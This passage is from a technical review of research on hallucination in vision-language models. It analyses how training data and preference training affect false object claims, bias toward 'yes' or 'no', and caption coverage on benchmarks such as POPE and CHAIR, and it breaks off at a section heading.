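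*InSight-doc* (2026), which trains a model to search long documents, seeks out unanswerable questions. Its developers started with 5,812 and kept 1,614 as candidates for training, choosing those on which Qwen3-VL-32B, a strong open model, failed to abstain correctly. This suggests that the model already handled most of the rest. Some of the labels are doubtful. For questions about research posters, the developers had GPT-5 answer from the poster alone and treated a question as unanswerable if GPT-5's answer didn't match the original. An answerable question that GPT-5 got wrong would therefore count as unanswerable, and training on it would reward false abstention.

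### From contents to habits

The examples in a dataset show what a model could learn, but it may learn a narrower habit. For VizWiz, Gurari and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions were unanswerable. A classifier that saw only the photo reached an average precision of 64, against 71.7 for one that also saw the question. Much of the task is therefore recognising bad photos. A model trained on VizWiz might learn to abstain when a photo is blurred but still say "tea" when shown a sharp photo of lidded cups.

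Errors in the data seem to carry over to the model. When Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, on LLaVA's data, its CHAIR score rose from 9.23% to 21.73%. When they first used other models to remove likely hallucinations from the data, the score rose only to 13.75%. Leftover errors may explain the remaining increase, or the model may have learned to write more detailed answers, in which mistakes are more common.

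A developer's reason for including certain examples is also weak evidence of what those examples teach. Some developers train on hard negatives, wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as whether a cup is left or right of a kettle. They usually reason that trouble combining such details contributes to hallucination. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested that link on three families of models, using 2,860 questions and grey images as a control, and found no evidence for it.

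Models can also learn more than the examples cover. *FINER* (2026) trained a model on questions containing a false detail, using one type of question at a time, such as those about several objects or about several attributes. The model improved on the other types too, which the paper attributes to a more general pattern of rejecting false details. But in all of these questions, the image contradicts the detail. A model that learns to reject a toaster that isn't there could still guess just as readily about things the image doesn't show, such as what is in a cup.

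## Training experiments on yes/no questions about objects

In 2023, many vision-language models wrongly said that absent objects were in an image. Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested on POPE, including LLaVA, answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. The other two, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, answered "yes" to 55% to 69%. Even when the absent objects were chosen at random, mPLUG-Owl, one of the first three, accepted about 93% of them.

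The most popular explanation was that the training data did little to teach models to answer "no". If every yes-or-no question in a dataset has the answer "yes", a model can answer them all correctly without using the image. Researchers could test this explanation by adding questions to the training data whose answer is "no".

### LRV-Instruction

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Their dataset, LRV-Instruction, has 400,000 examples covering 16 kinds of task. Some are negative instructions, which presuppose something false about the image and come with an answer that corrects it. There are three kinds:

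- **Nonexistent objects.** The request mentions something that is not in the picture, such as a hot air balloon.
- **Wrong attributes.** The object is there but the description is false. One request puts a woman in blue pants and a pink shirt that she is not wearing.
- **Wrong knowledge.** The request changes a name, date, event or other fact in the caption of a news photo or chart.

GPT-4 wrote the examples from text, as it had for LLaVA, but this time it had more detailed information about each image. Most images came from Visual Genome, where people have described about 21 regions of each picture. GPT-4 received these descriptions with the position and size of each region. For the first kind of negative instruction, it had to write six "misleading instructions with nonexistent elements", some phrased as questions and some as statements, and explain what was wrong. For the second kind,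 it had to write instructions that gave existing objects the wrong attributes.

The developers removed answers longer than 30 words, since long answers tend to add details that the image doesn't support. They also removed questions about facial expressions, because the Visual Genome descriptions don't cover them and GPT-4's answers could only have been guesses. Ten expert annotators then checked 500 examples. They judged 91% of the instructions appropriate for the image and 85% of the answers acceptable. If that sample is representative, about 60,000 of the 400,000 answers are not acceptable.

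The knowledge examples may also teach the model to go beyond the evidence it is given. A news caption often names people and places that nobody could identify from the photo alone. When an answer replaces a false name with the right one, the answer is true, but it teaches the model to state a fact that only the caption supports.

### Changing the mix

In their most informative test, Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the ratio of positive to negative examples in the training data. They then told the model to answer "yes" or "no" and measured its accuracy separately on positive and negative instructions from their own evaluation set.

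| Training mix | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 97% | 5% |
| Two positives per negative | 95% | 50% |
| Equal numbers | 92% | 85% |
| Two negatives per positive | 87% | 86% |
| All negative | 10% | 98% |

Training only on positives reproduced the "yes" bias of 2023 almost exactly, and training only on negatives produced a bias toward "no". A model trained only on negatives would reject the toaster, but it would usually reject the kettle too. Compared with all-positive training, the equal mix scored five points lower on positives and 80 points higher on negatives.

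Training only on negative questions does not always do this much damage. *FINER* trained InternVL-3.5-8B, a newer open model, with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Training only on negative questions improved the model, though training on both positive and negative questions worked better.

### Looking at the image or just saying "no"

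A model can get better at rejecting absent objects by telling them apart from present ones more reliably, or by saying "no" more often. Signal detection theory separates the two by treating each answer as a comparison between evidence and a threshold, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains in a study of when language models act. For a question about an object, the model answers "yes" if its evidence that the object is present exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false "yes" answers but makes the model miss more objects that are present. Reducing both errors requires a larger gap between the evidence for present and absent objects.

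Let H be the share of present objects to which the model says "yes" and F the share of absent objects to which it says "yes". Sensitivity, d′, and bias, c, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A model that says "yes" equally often to present and absent objects has a d′ of zero. The value of c is negative when the model leans towards "yes" and positive when it leans towards "no". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses the method to test whether models can recognise individual animals, equates a d′ of 1 with 69% accuracy on a balanced test and a d′ of 2 with 84%.

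Liu, Lin and colleagues did not report d′, but it can be calculated from their accuracy figures. They tested two models before and after training, using MME, a set of yes-or-no image questions written by other researchers.

| Model | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 62% | 55% | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| mPLUG-Owl, trained on LRV-Instruction | 69% | 78% | 1.27 | 0.14 |
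| MiniGPT-4, original | 53% | 54% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| MiniGPT-4, trained on LRV-Instruction | 58% | 68% | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Both models' bias shifted slightly towards "no", but most of the improvement is in sensitivity (d′). If mPLUG-Owl had kept its original d′ and only raised its threshold for answering "yes" until it got 78% of the negatives right, its accuracy on positives would have fallen to about 37%, but it actually rose to 69%.

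The same calculation for the five training mixes gives a d′ of 0.24 for all-positive training, 1.64, 2.44 and 2.21 for the three mixtures, and 0.77 for all-negative training. The values for the two extremes are rough because small rounding differences affect them. Still, the mix clearly affected both how well the model distinguished true requests from false ones and which answer it preferred.

### What the gain can be credited to

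Higher sensitivity does not prove that the negatives taught mPLUG-Owl to look at the image. The developers replaced all of the LLaVA data in its training set with LRV-Instruction, so the new model was also trained on more tasks, shorter answers and targets based on fuller descriptions. They credit the improvement on positives to the greater variety of tasks. Accuracy on GQA, a general test of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 41% to 64%, which also suggests that much more changed than how often the model answers "no". Some of the gain on MME may come from answering in the expected format, because a reply that is neither "yes" nor "no" lowers the score on both kinds of question.

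The test of mixing ratios is better controlled, but wording could have helped the model there. GPT-4 wrote the negatives when asked for misleading instructions, and these may be worded differently from ordinary ones. If so, a model could learn to recognise them without the image. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* lists three things a model might learn from such training: better vision, the expected answer format, or patterns in how the questions are phrased. Its grey-image control helps separate these, because a model that still does well with a grey image must be using the text. The main LRV-Instruction experiments had no such control.

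POPE avoids the problem of phrasing, since all its questions have the same form. On POPE, the trained mPLUG-Owl improved most where the test was easiest:

| POPE set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 86% |
| Popular | 57% | 73% |
| Adversarial | 60% | 65% |

The random set is also the one on which a model can raise its score without looking at the image. Its present objects are mostly common things, such as people, while its absent objects come from the whole list of 80, so a model can do well by guessing "yes" for a person and "no" for a toaster. The adversarial set penalises that strategy. An accuracy of 65% and the reported F1 of 0.73 on that set imply that the trained model still said "yes" to roughly 65% of the questions about absent objects. The model leaned slightly towards "no" on MME but strongly towards "yes" on these questions, so a model's bias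 on one test may not hold on another.

Training also improved open-ended answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the accuracy of replies to the negative instructions from 0 to 10. The average for mPLUG-Owl rose from 4.20 to 8.90 on nonexistent objects, from 2.46 to 6.50 on wrong attributes and from 2.57 to 6.25 on wrong knowledge. GPT-4 had also written the training answers and might favour replies that resemble its own. However, three human experts also preferred the trained model to the five others it was compared with.

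### When a better score is only a change of bias

Later work shows that a shift between "yes" and "no" can easily be mistaken for better vision. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examined contrastive decoding, a family of methods that change how a model picks its words without retraining it. One version runs the model on the real image and on a distorted copy, then lowers the probability of answers the model favours for the distorted copy. This is meant to remove hallucinations, but LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered "no" to distorted images, so the method pushed it towards "yes". The d′ values below follow from the accuracies and "yes" rates in the paper.

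| POPE set | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.75 |
| MSCOCO, random | Contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% | 2.46 |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 1.77 |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1.74 |

On the MSCOCO photos the model had answered "no" too often, so the push towards "yes" improved its accuracy even though its sensitivity fell. On the GQA photos it already tended to answer "yes", and its accuracy dropped. Yin and colleagues got gains comparable to contrastive decoding's just by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt.

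Preference training can shift a model's answers towards either "yes" or "no". *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test built from paired images and questions, and that its preference training shifted them towards "no". The paper attributes this shift to better perception and reasoning, but the shift alone cannot establish that. In Neuhaus and Hein's results on POPE's adversarial set, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for 24% of absent objects, and a version with further preference training did so for 34%. The second version also recognised slightly more of the present objects, and its d′ was 2.16, close to the first version's 2.22.

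### POPE and its successors

POPE is now a poor measure of progress. Besides the wrong "yes" labels, Neuhaus and Hein found that 1.7% of its "no" labels were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. These shares are small, but they matter because newer models make so few mistakes on the random set. Correcting the labels roughly doubled the number of false "yes" answers on that set for most models. For Ovis2-4B, the count rose from 24 to 49. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 on the original labels but fell to tenth of 17 models on the corrected ones.

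Researchers still use the test. *Mask What Matters* (2026) adopts the corrected labels for the MSCOCO photos. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports that its method raised average F1 on POPE to 87.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6% for InstructBLIP, both models from 2023. Thirteen of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had already scored above 87.7% on the original labels without any added method. A flat POPE score can also hide an improvement in captions, as it nearly did in Lee and Hwang's experiment.

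Harder tests show that the "yes" bias has not gone away. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a web collection of billions of images for ones that make a model report objects that aren't there. Their system keeps an image if the model says an object is present but a separate object detector finds no sign of it. They found more than 950,000 such images, many in clusters with an obvious theme. For instance, sheet music made one model report a cello, and natural waterfalls made another report a dam.

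Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark called DASH-B from the images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people checked that each object was absent. Three other open models correctly rejected 95% to 97% of absent objects on POPE but only 41% to 60% on DASH-B. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rejected 77%. Because the benchmark uses images that had already fooled two models, these figures show that the weakness persists but not how often it would affect an ordinary user.

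They also ran a small training experiment that isolates the effect of extra examples better than the LRV-Instruction comparison does. For each object, they fine-tuned Google's PaliGemma on 200 images that had fooled it, with the answer "no", and 400 images that contained the object, with the answer "yes". Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. The model improved on both present and absent objects, so it had not just become more likely to say "no". However, its accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%, as did its scores on captioning and general questions.

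Another result from Augustin and colleagues suggests that the benefit of such training can depend heavily on how a question is worded. PaliGemma's original training had included yes-or-no questions about objects. Augustin and colleagues collected images for which it wrongly answered "yes" to "Can you see a dam in this image?" or the same question about another object. Across 11 wordings, it repeated the mistake 72% of the time on average. When the question was "Is a dam in the image?", which is close to the wording used in its training, the rate was only 31%. The images were the same, so the model had enough information to reject many of these objects but often did so only when the wording was close to that of its training.

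Relations between objects remain difficult too. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" about a beach photo in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. Both women and volleyball are in the photo, so a model that checks only which objects are present will answer "yes". They looked at cases where the model had wrongly filled in a blank in a caption when given only the text. When the model corrected its guess after seeing the image, it rejected the false relation 53% to 61% of the time, compared with only 16% to 30% when it kept the wrong guess. In the cases where it kept the wrong guess, it still confirmed true relations 74% to 89% of the time.

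### Why a correct "no" is not an abstention

These experiments give reasonable evidence that balanced training can help models distinguish what an image shows from what it doesn't, at least for questions like those in training. They do not test abstention, because if a model is asked whether a photo contains a toaster and it doesn't, "no" is a correct answer based on the photo. LRV-Instruction's negative instructions train a model to correct false claims about an image that is present. They do not use blank or wrong images to teach it to decline.

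Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 photos from MSCOCO's training set, which many developers use. When they covered the laptop in a photo of a woman showing a girl something on its screen, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL all still answered that it was there. Overall, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recognised 95% of the visible objects but answered that a covered object was absent only 49% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. The smallest Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters, correctly rejected 94% of covered objects, while the largest, with 72 billion, rejected 64%.

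The test counts "no" as the right answer, which is fair if the question is only about what is visible. But a careful person might say that the patch hides whatever the woman is pointing at, which could be a laptop. That reply would describe the evidence better than "yes" or "no", but the test can't give it credit.

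## Training experiments on detailed captions

A yes-or-no question requires a model to answer about a specific object, but a model writing a caption can avoid a mistake about an object by leaving it out. Experiments on captions therefore need to measure both caption faithfulness, the degree to which a caption's statements are true of the image, and coverage, the share of the image's contents that the caption mentions.

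### Errors that follow from the words

In 2018, five years before LLaVA, Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models that wrote only about nine words per photo. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions named an absent object. Models with separate features for different regions of the photo did better. In one model, TopDown, removing the attention mechanism, which weights the regions, raised the share of captions with an absent object from 10.8% to 14.2%, and removing the regional features raised it to 25.7%.

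To trace the errors, they trained two simpler models. One predicted objects from the photo alone, and the other predicted the next word of a caption from the words before it. In one case, a captioning model wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photo had no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. The versions of TopDown that hallucinated most tended to make errors that the language model would also have made, as in this example. The most commonly hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top".

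Hallucinated objects also appeared late, at the sixth word on average. One error could lead to another, as when a hallucinated cat was followed by a hallucinated chair. Early in training, one model's errors were more consistent with the language model, and later they were more consistent with the image model. This suggests that the model learned to write fluently before it learned to use the photo.

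Training captioning models for higher CIDEr scores could make them mention absent objects more often. CIDEr, a standard captioning score, measures how closely a caption resembles the ones people wrote for the same photo. In the main comparison, reinforcement learning on CIDEr raised the share of TopDown's captions that mentioned an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, found a similar effect in larger models pretrained on millions of images with text. On photos of unfamiliar objects, CIDEr training raised the share for a model called VinVL from 21.2% to 32.1%. After the same training, another model described a mirror on top of a chest of drawers that had none. A likely guess can raise the average CIDEr score even if it is sometimes wrong, much as guessing helps on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

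### Captions that name what the encoder cannot see

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) directly compared yes-or-no questions with captions. CHAIR alone was inadequate for this, because InstructBLIP scored almost perfectly while writing only 2.3 words per caption. So they asked four models to describe the same 100 photos in detail. GPT-4 identified the objects in each caption and matched them against human annotations.

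| Model | Accuracy on POPE, adversarial set | Captions with an absent object | Absent share of all objects named | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 57.1% | 72% | 19.7% | 92 |
| LLaVA 13B | 63.9% | 79% | 23.8% | 108 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 72.1% | 72% | 22.3% | 108 |
| Shikra 7B | 82.9% | 83% | 24.4% | 109 |

Shikra was the most accurate model on all three POPE sets, yet 83% of its captions mentioned an object that was not in the photo. The caption test used only 100 photos, so chance could explain how the models ranked on it. But all four did badly, and their large differences on POPE did not carry over to captions.

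Zhai and colleagues then varied the parts of LLaVA. A larger language model made little difference, with 82%, 79% and 82% of captions naming an absent object at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. More instruction data went with more such captions:

| Training examples | Captions with an absent object | Absent share of all objects named | Coverage | Objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
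| 80,000 | 72% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 9.2 | 92 |
| 158,000 | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 9.3 | 110 |
| 2.4 million | 87% | 23.3% | 47.5% | 18.1 | 297 |

The change at the last step, to 2.4 million training examples, is mostly an effect of longer captions. The model named twice as many objects, so each caption had more chances to include an error, but the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell slightly. The step from 80,000 to 158,000 examples is better evidence of harm, because the number of objects named hardly changed while the share that were absent rose by more than five percentage points.

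The developers looked through the training captions and concluded that GPT-4 had not invented any objects. It had named objects that the MSCOCO annotators had labelled but are very hard to see, such as a person with only their knees visible, or passengers behind a train window. This may partly explain why HalluciDoctor found so many absent objects in the same data, since an object detector that misses a tiny remote control would count it as absent.

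They propose that a model trained on such captions learns to connect a word with what the object looks like if the encoder registers the object, but can only connect it with other words if the encoder doesn't. Suppose that 30% of the training captions that mention a kettle and cups also mention a spoon, and that the spoon is always too small for the encoder to register. The image then adds no information about the spoon, so the model with the lowest loss will give "spoon" a probability of 0.3 after "a kettle and two cups", whether or not the photo shows a spoon.

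If this is right, sharper vision should help. When Zhai and colleagues raised the resolution of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 112 to 224 and then 336 pixels, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 79% to 74% and then 64%, while coverage rose slightly. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were less clear. The share was 79% at both 224 and 336 pixels, and 72% when the model received the photo as a grid of nine tiles. The paper prints identical figures for the larger model at 112 pixels and the smaller one at 224, so one of those rows was probably copied by mistake. Dai and colleagues also found that finer detail helped, since halving the width of the patches into which the encoder divides a photo lowered the share from 17.9% to 14.7% with encoders of about the same size.

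### Marking the guesses

Zhai and colleagues wanted a model that could separate what it saw from what it inferred, without removing every inferred object. One of their examples is a photo of a cat's paw reaching under a door, from which a robot should infer that a cat is behind the door and not push the door.

They used an object detector called RAM as a stand-in for what a vision encoder can see. For 10,000 captions, GPT-4 wrote a description using only the labelled objects that RAM had found. In another 23,000, they kept LLaVA's original caption but put square brackets around the objects that RAM had missed. They then froze the model and trained a single added matrix W, which changes the vector e from which the model predicts each word:

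$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e$$

During training, ε was −1 for the captions with only detected objects and +1 for the others. A user can later choose any value in between.

With the setting at −1, the 13-billion-parameter model named an absent object in 43% of captions, compared with 64% for the original LLaVA. Coverage stayed at about 34% and the captions grew from 109 to 136 words, so the model did not improve by saying less. The rate did not change smoothly with the setting, since it was 66% at −0.5. The 13-billion-parameter model also kept the brackets, which may have affected the scoring. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without brackets improved less, from 82% to 76%, again with steady coverage.

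The scoring matters more for the paper's headline result, a 44% reduction in hallucination. Zhai and colleagues got this result in a simpler experiment, by fine-tuning LLaVA on the bracketed captions. They did not count a bracketed object as an error even if it was absent from the image. Their figures imply that the rate with all absent objects counted is about 25.5%, almost the same as the original model's 25.3%.

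But it had learned to mark many of them. Of the objects in brackets, 64% were absent from the image, compared with 17% of the others. If the reader knows what the brackets mean, marking guesses this way is closer to answering only from the evidence than writing a shorter caption would be. The model added the brackets to new captions itself, which also shows that it had some information about which of its claims were guesses.

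### Editing captions to fit the model

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, applied the same idea to the training data. Their method, KnowAda, finds the details in a caption that a particular model can't make out and removes them before training. It has four steps:

1. Google's Gemini writes questions that the caption answers, typically about 13 per photo.
2. The model answers each question ten times while looking at the photo.
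3. Gemini marks the answers against the caption. The difficulty of a question is the share of answers that are wrong.
4. Gemini rewrites the caption, removing or generalising any detail whose difficulty is above a threshold T.

One photo shows a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked below. The model named the monorail wrongly in 4 of 10 attempts and miscounted the limousines in 6. With T at 50%, KnowAda would change only "three limousines", to "vehicles". With T at 20%, the setting in the main experiments, it would change both details. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, rewriting at the 20% setting shortened the average human-written caption from 122 to 81 words.

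Yanuka and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the original and the edited captions. They split each caption the models generated into separate statements, and three people judged each statement against the photo. In the table, coverage is the share of statements in the reference caption that the model's caption matched.

| Model and source of training captions | Contradicted statements, before → after editing | Coverage | Words per caption |
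|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, human | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| LLaVA-7B, Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA, Gemini | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% | 71 → 51 |
| PaliGemma, human | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
| PaliGemma, Gemini | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% | 72 → 54 |

The first column of percentages gives shares of the statements the model wrote. The paper's formula instead divides by the number of statements in the reference caption. This must be a mistake, because the human-rated shares of contradicted and supported statements add up to 100% in every case except TinyLLaVA trained on human captions, which the table leaves out.

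The results varied widely by model. TinyLLaVA made far fewer errors without losing coverage. LLaVA-7B halved its error rate on human captions but lost a third of its coverage, and PaliGemma barely changed. These ratings come from only 20 photos per model.

Zhai and colleagues proposed that details the model can't see cause hallucination. If so, removing those details should work much better than removing others. Yanuka and colleagues also repeated the LLaVA-7B experiment with details removed at random. By automatic rating, the share of contradicted statements was 47.2% with the original captions, 33.7% with KnowAda and 34.7% with random removal. Random removal achieved more than nine tenths of KnowAda's reduction, though with slightly lower coverage (23.9% against 25.8%).

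This doesn't rule out the mechanism. The model failed about six of the 13 questions on a typical caption, so random removal would have deleted many details it couldn't see. KnowAda also gave a better balance of accuracy and coverage than cutting whole sentences or asking Gemini to simplify the captions. Still, most of the gain seems to come from training on less detailed captions, whichever details are missing.

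The procedure can also miss details that the model can't see. Gemini marks the answers against the caption, so the model will pass if it guesses well. If a caption described the lidded cups as "two cups of tea" and the model answered "tea" nine times out of ten, KnowAda would treat the tea as visible to the model and leave it in the caption. Asking the same questions with a blank image would have exposed such guesses.

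### Leaving something out and admitting a gap

Suppose KnowAda did remove the tea, and the model learned to write "a kettle and two lidded cups on a counter". That caption claims only what the photo shows, so it meets part of the demand for restraint. It doesn't need to say that the cups' contents are unknown, because nobody asked about them and a description need not list everything the photo leaves unclear.

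But the reader can't tell why a caption leaves something out. If it doesn't mention a toaster, there may be no toaster on the counter, or the model may have been unable to identify the object in the corner, or it may have treated the toaster as unimportant. This matters most to people who can't check the photo. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred correct captions and others preferred fuller ones. A caption such as "there is an appliance in the corner, too blurred to identify" would serve both groups.

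KnowAda never trains a model to write such a sentence. Changing "three limousines" to "vehicles" is closer to restraint than deleting the phrase, because the general word states what the model can support. But learning to write "vehicles" doesn't teach the model to say it can't count them when a user asks how many there are. Yanuka and colleagues tested only captions and left question answering to future work. A model trained on the edited captions might well still answer "tea" when asked about the cups.

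### Training on preferences

The caption experiments so far trained models to imitate written captions. Other developers have used preference training. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the false parts of about 1,400 answers from the model Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, and positions, numbers and attributes for most of the rest.

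The training used a version of direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair of answers is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the image and request, y_w is the corrected answer, and y_l is the original. The model being trained is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model, relative to the frozen copy, makes the corrected answer more likely and the original less likely. RLHF-V also gives the corrected words five times the weight of the unchanged ones, so the model learns mainly from what the annotators changed.

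The share of descriptions with an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On a wider test, where people looked for errors of any kind, the share of faulty answers fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of that drop came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, which lowered the share to 65.1% without any preference training. Answers were rated more informative, rising from 33.4 to 40.0, but a score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3. A model trained on LRV-Instruction, which had excluded long answers, scored 47.3 for detail, and people found errors in 82.9% of its answers.

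The paper also reports that RLHF-V is less inclined to add objects that suit the scene. Its hallucination rate for common kitchen objects was 2.1 points higher in kitchen photos than across all photos, compared with 5.0 points higher for LLaVA-1.5. But RLHF-V hallucinated these objects much less often in both sets of photos, so its relative increase was larger. Its rate rose by more than half in kitchens, from 3.8% to 5.9%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a quarter. The training made these hallucinations rarer, at least in kitchens, but did not make them depend less on the setting.

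Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the human annotators with an open model. They sampled several answers to each request and split each answer into separate claims. They turned every claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", for the labelling model to answer from the image. The answer with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one. With this training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that named an absent object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and the share of answers in which people found an error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. When a 12-billion-parameter model labelled its own answers, its share of descriptions naming an absent object also fell, from 19.4% to 4.5%, so it could evidently recognise many of its own errors when asked about them one at a time.

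The developers kept the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers within a word of each other so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. However, the scoring subtracts a point for each rejected claim and gives nothing for a correct one, so an answer can still be preferred for making fewer checkable claims in the same number of words.

### Comparing errors at equal coverage

RLAIF-V's captions turned out roughly that way in Lee (2026). *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four preference-trained versions of it, RLAIF-V and three others. CHAIR-DPO, from 2025, bases its preferences on the CHAIR score. CSR has the model score its own answers with help from CLIP, and HA-DPO uses rejected answers with hallucinations inserted on purpose. Each model described 500 MSCOCO photos. Coverage here is the share of labelled object types that the captions mention.

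| Model | CHAIR_i | Coverage | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| with RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| with CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| with CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| with HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four made fewer errors than the original model but covered less. RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer captions than the original while naming a third fewer kinds of object. None was significantly better than the original on a score that combines coverage with the accuracy of the objects named.

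Lee then estimated how much of the improvement was possible without training. At each step, a model gives some probability to a marker that ends the answer, and raising that probability by a fixed amount makes the model stop earlier. Lee did this to the original LLaVA until its coverage matched that of each trained model, then compared their errors. RLAIF-V's gain in CHAIR_i was 11.0 points, of which 4.25 remained at equal coverage, so early stopping reproduced 61% of the gain (1 − 4.25/11.0). It reproduced 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a reliable estimate. On a second set of 500 photos, early stopping reproduced 58% of the gain for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR.

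Early stopping works because errors build up towards the end of a caption, as they did in 2018. Training also affects when a model ends a caption. *Less is More* (2024) removed the 20% of training examples that most weakened a model's tendency to stop, and hallucinations fell by about 23%. When it instead removed the 20% that weakened this tendency least, the model's captions nearly doubled in length, although the average length of the training captions had hardly changed.

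The preference-trained models still wrote long captions, though, so they did not simply stop early. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, they regained only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, and at least 94% of the objects in the added text were ones they had already named. Yet for each of the three models, the original model's captions of the same photos named nearly half of the objects it had missed. Lee then added back the objects from the original captions that the original model had been most confident about. This restored nearly all the coverage, but more than half of the added objects were wrong. At that level of coverage, RLAIF-V still had a clear advantage over an original model stopped slightly early, but CHAIR-DPO and CSR no longer did.

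The results on POPE fit the same pattern. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original LLaVA because it answered "yes" less often. When Lee shifted the original model's answers towards "no" by the same amount, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of each trained model's on every set. In signal detection terms, training mostly changed the threshold for saying "yes" on these questions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a more extreme case in speech recognition, where a model trained partly on non-speech audio invented text much less often but recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, down from 69.8%.

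The RLAIF-V model seems to have learned something about images as well. Lee measured how much models trained with each method favoured real objects over absent ones in a fixed caption, first with the right photo and then with a different one. Only the RLAIF-V model showed a large preference for real objects that depended on having the right photo. It also kept the largest advantage at equal coverage.

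Methods that don't change the model's weights have a similar drawback. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, used three models to test six ways of reducing hallucination during text generation. The methods that lowered hallucination also lowered coverage or detail, and the gains did not reliably carry over to a broader test of perception and reasoning.

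Lee's figures come from one model released in 2023 and a single wording of the request, but the same problem appears in newer work. Lee notes that CHiP (2025) lowered coverage on LLaVA-1.6 at a similar caption length. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) examines captions that say less after reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent model. In that paper, however, direct preference optimisation improved a score that combines accuracy and coverage, so the loss of coverage may depend on the model and the training data.

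## Tests of released models with the image removed or replaced

The caption experiments always supplied the right photo, so raters had to check each claim against it. Scoring is simpler without a photo because any description of the image is unsupported, and the right reply to every question about it is that the model received no image. Researchers can run this test on any released model, even one whose training data are secret.

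### Phantom-0

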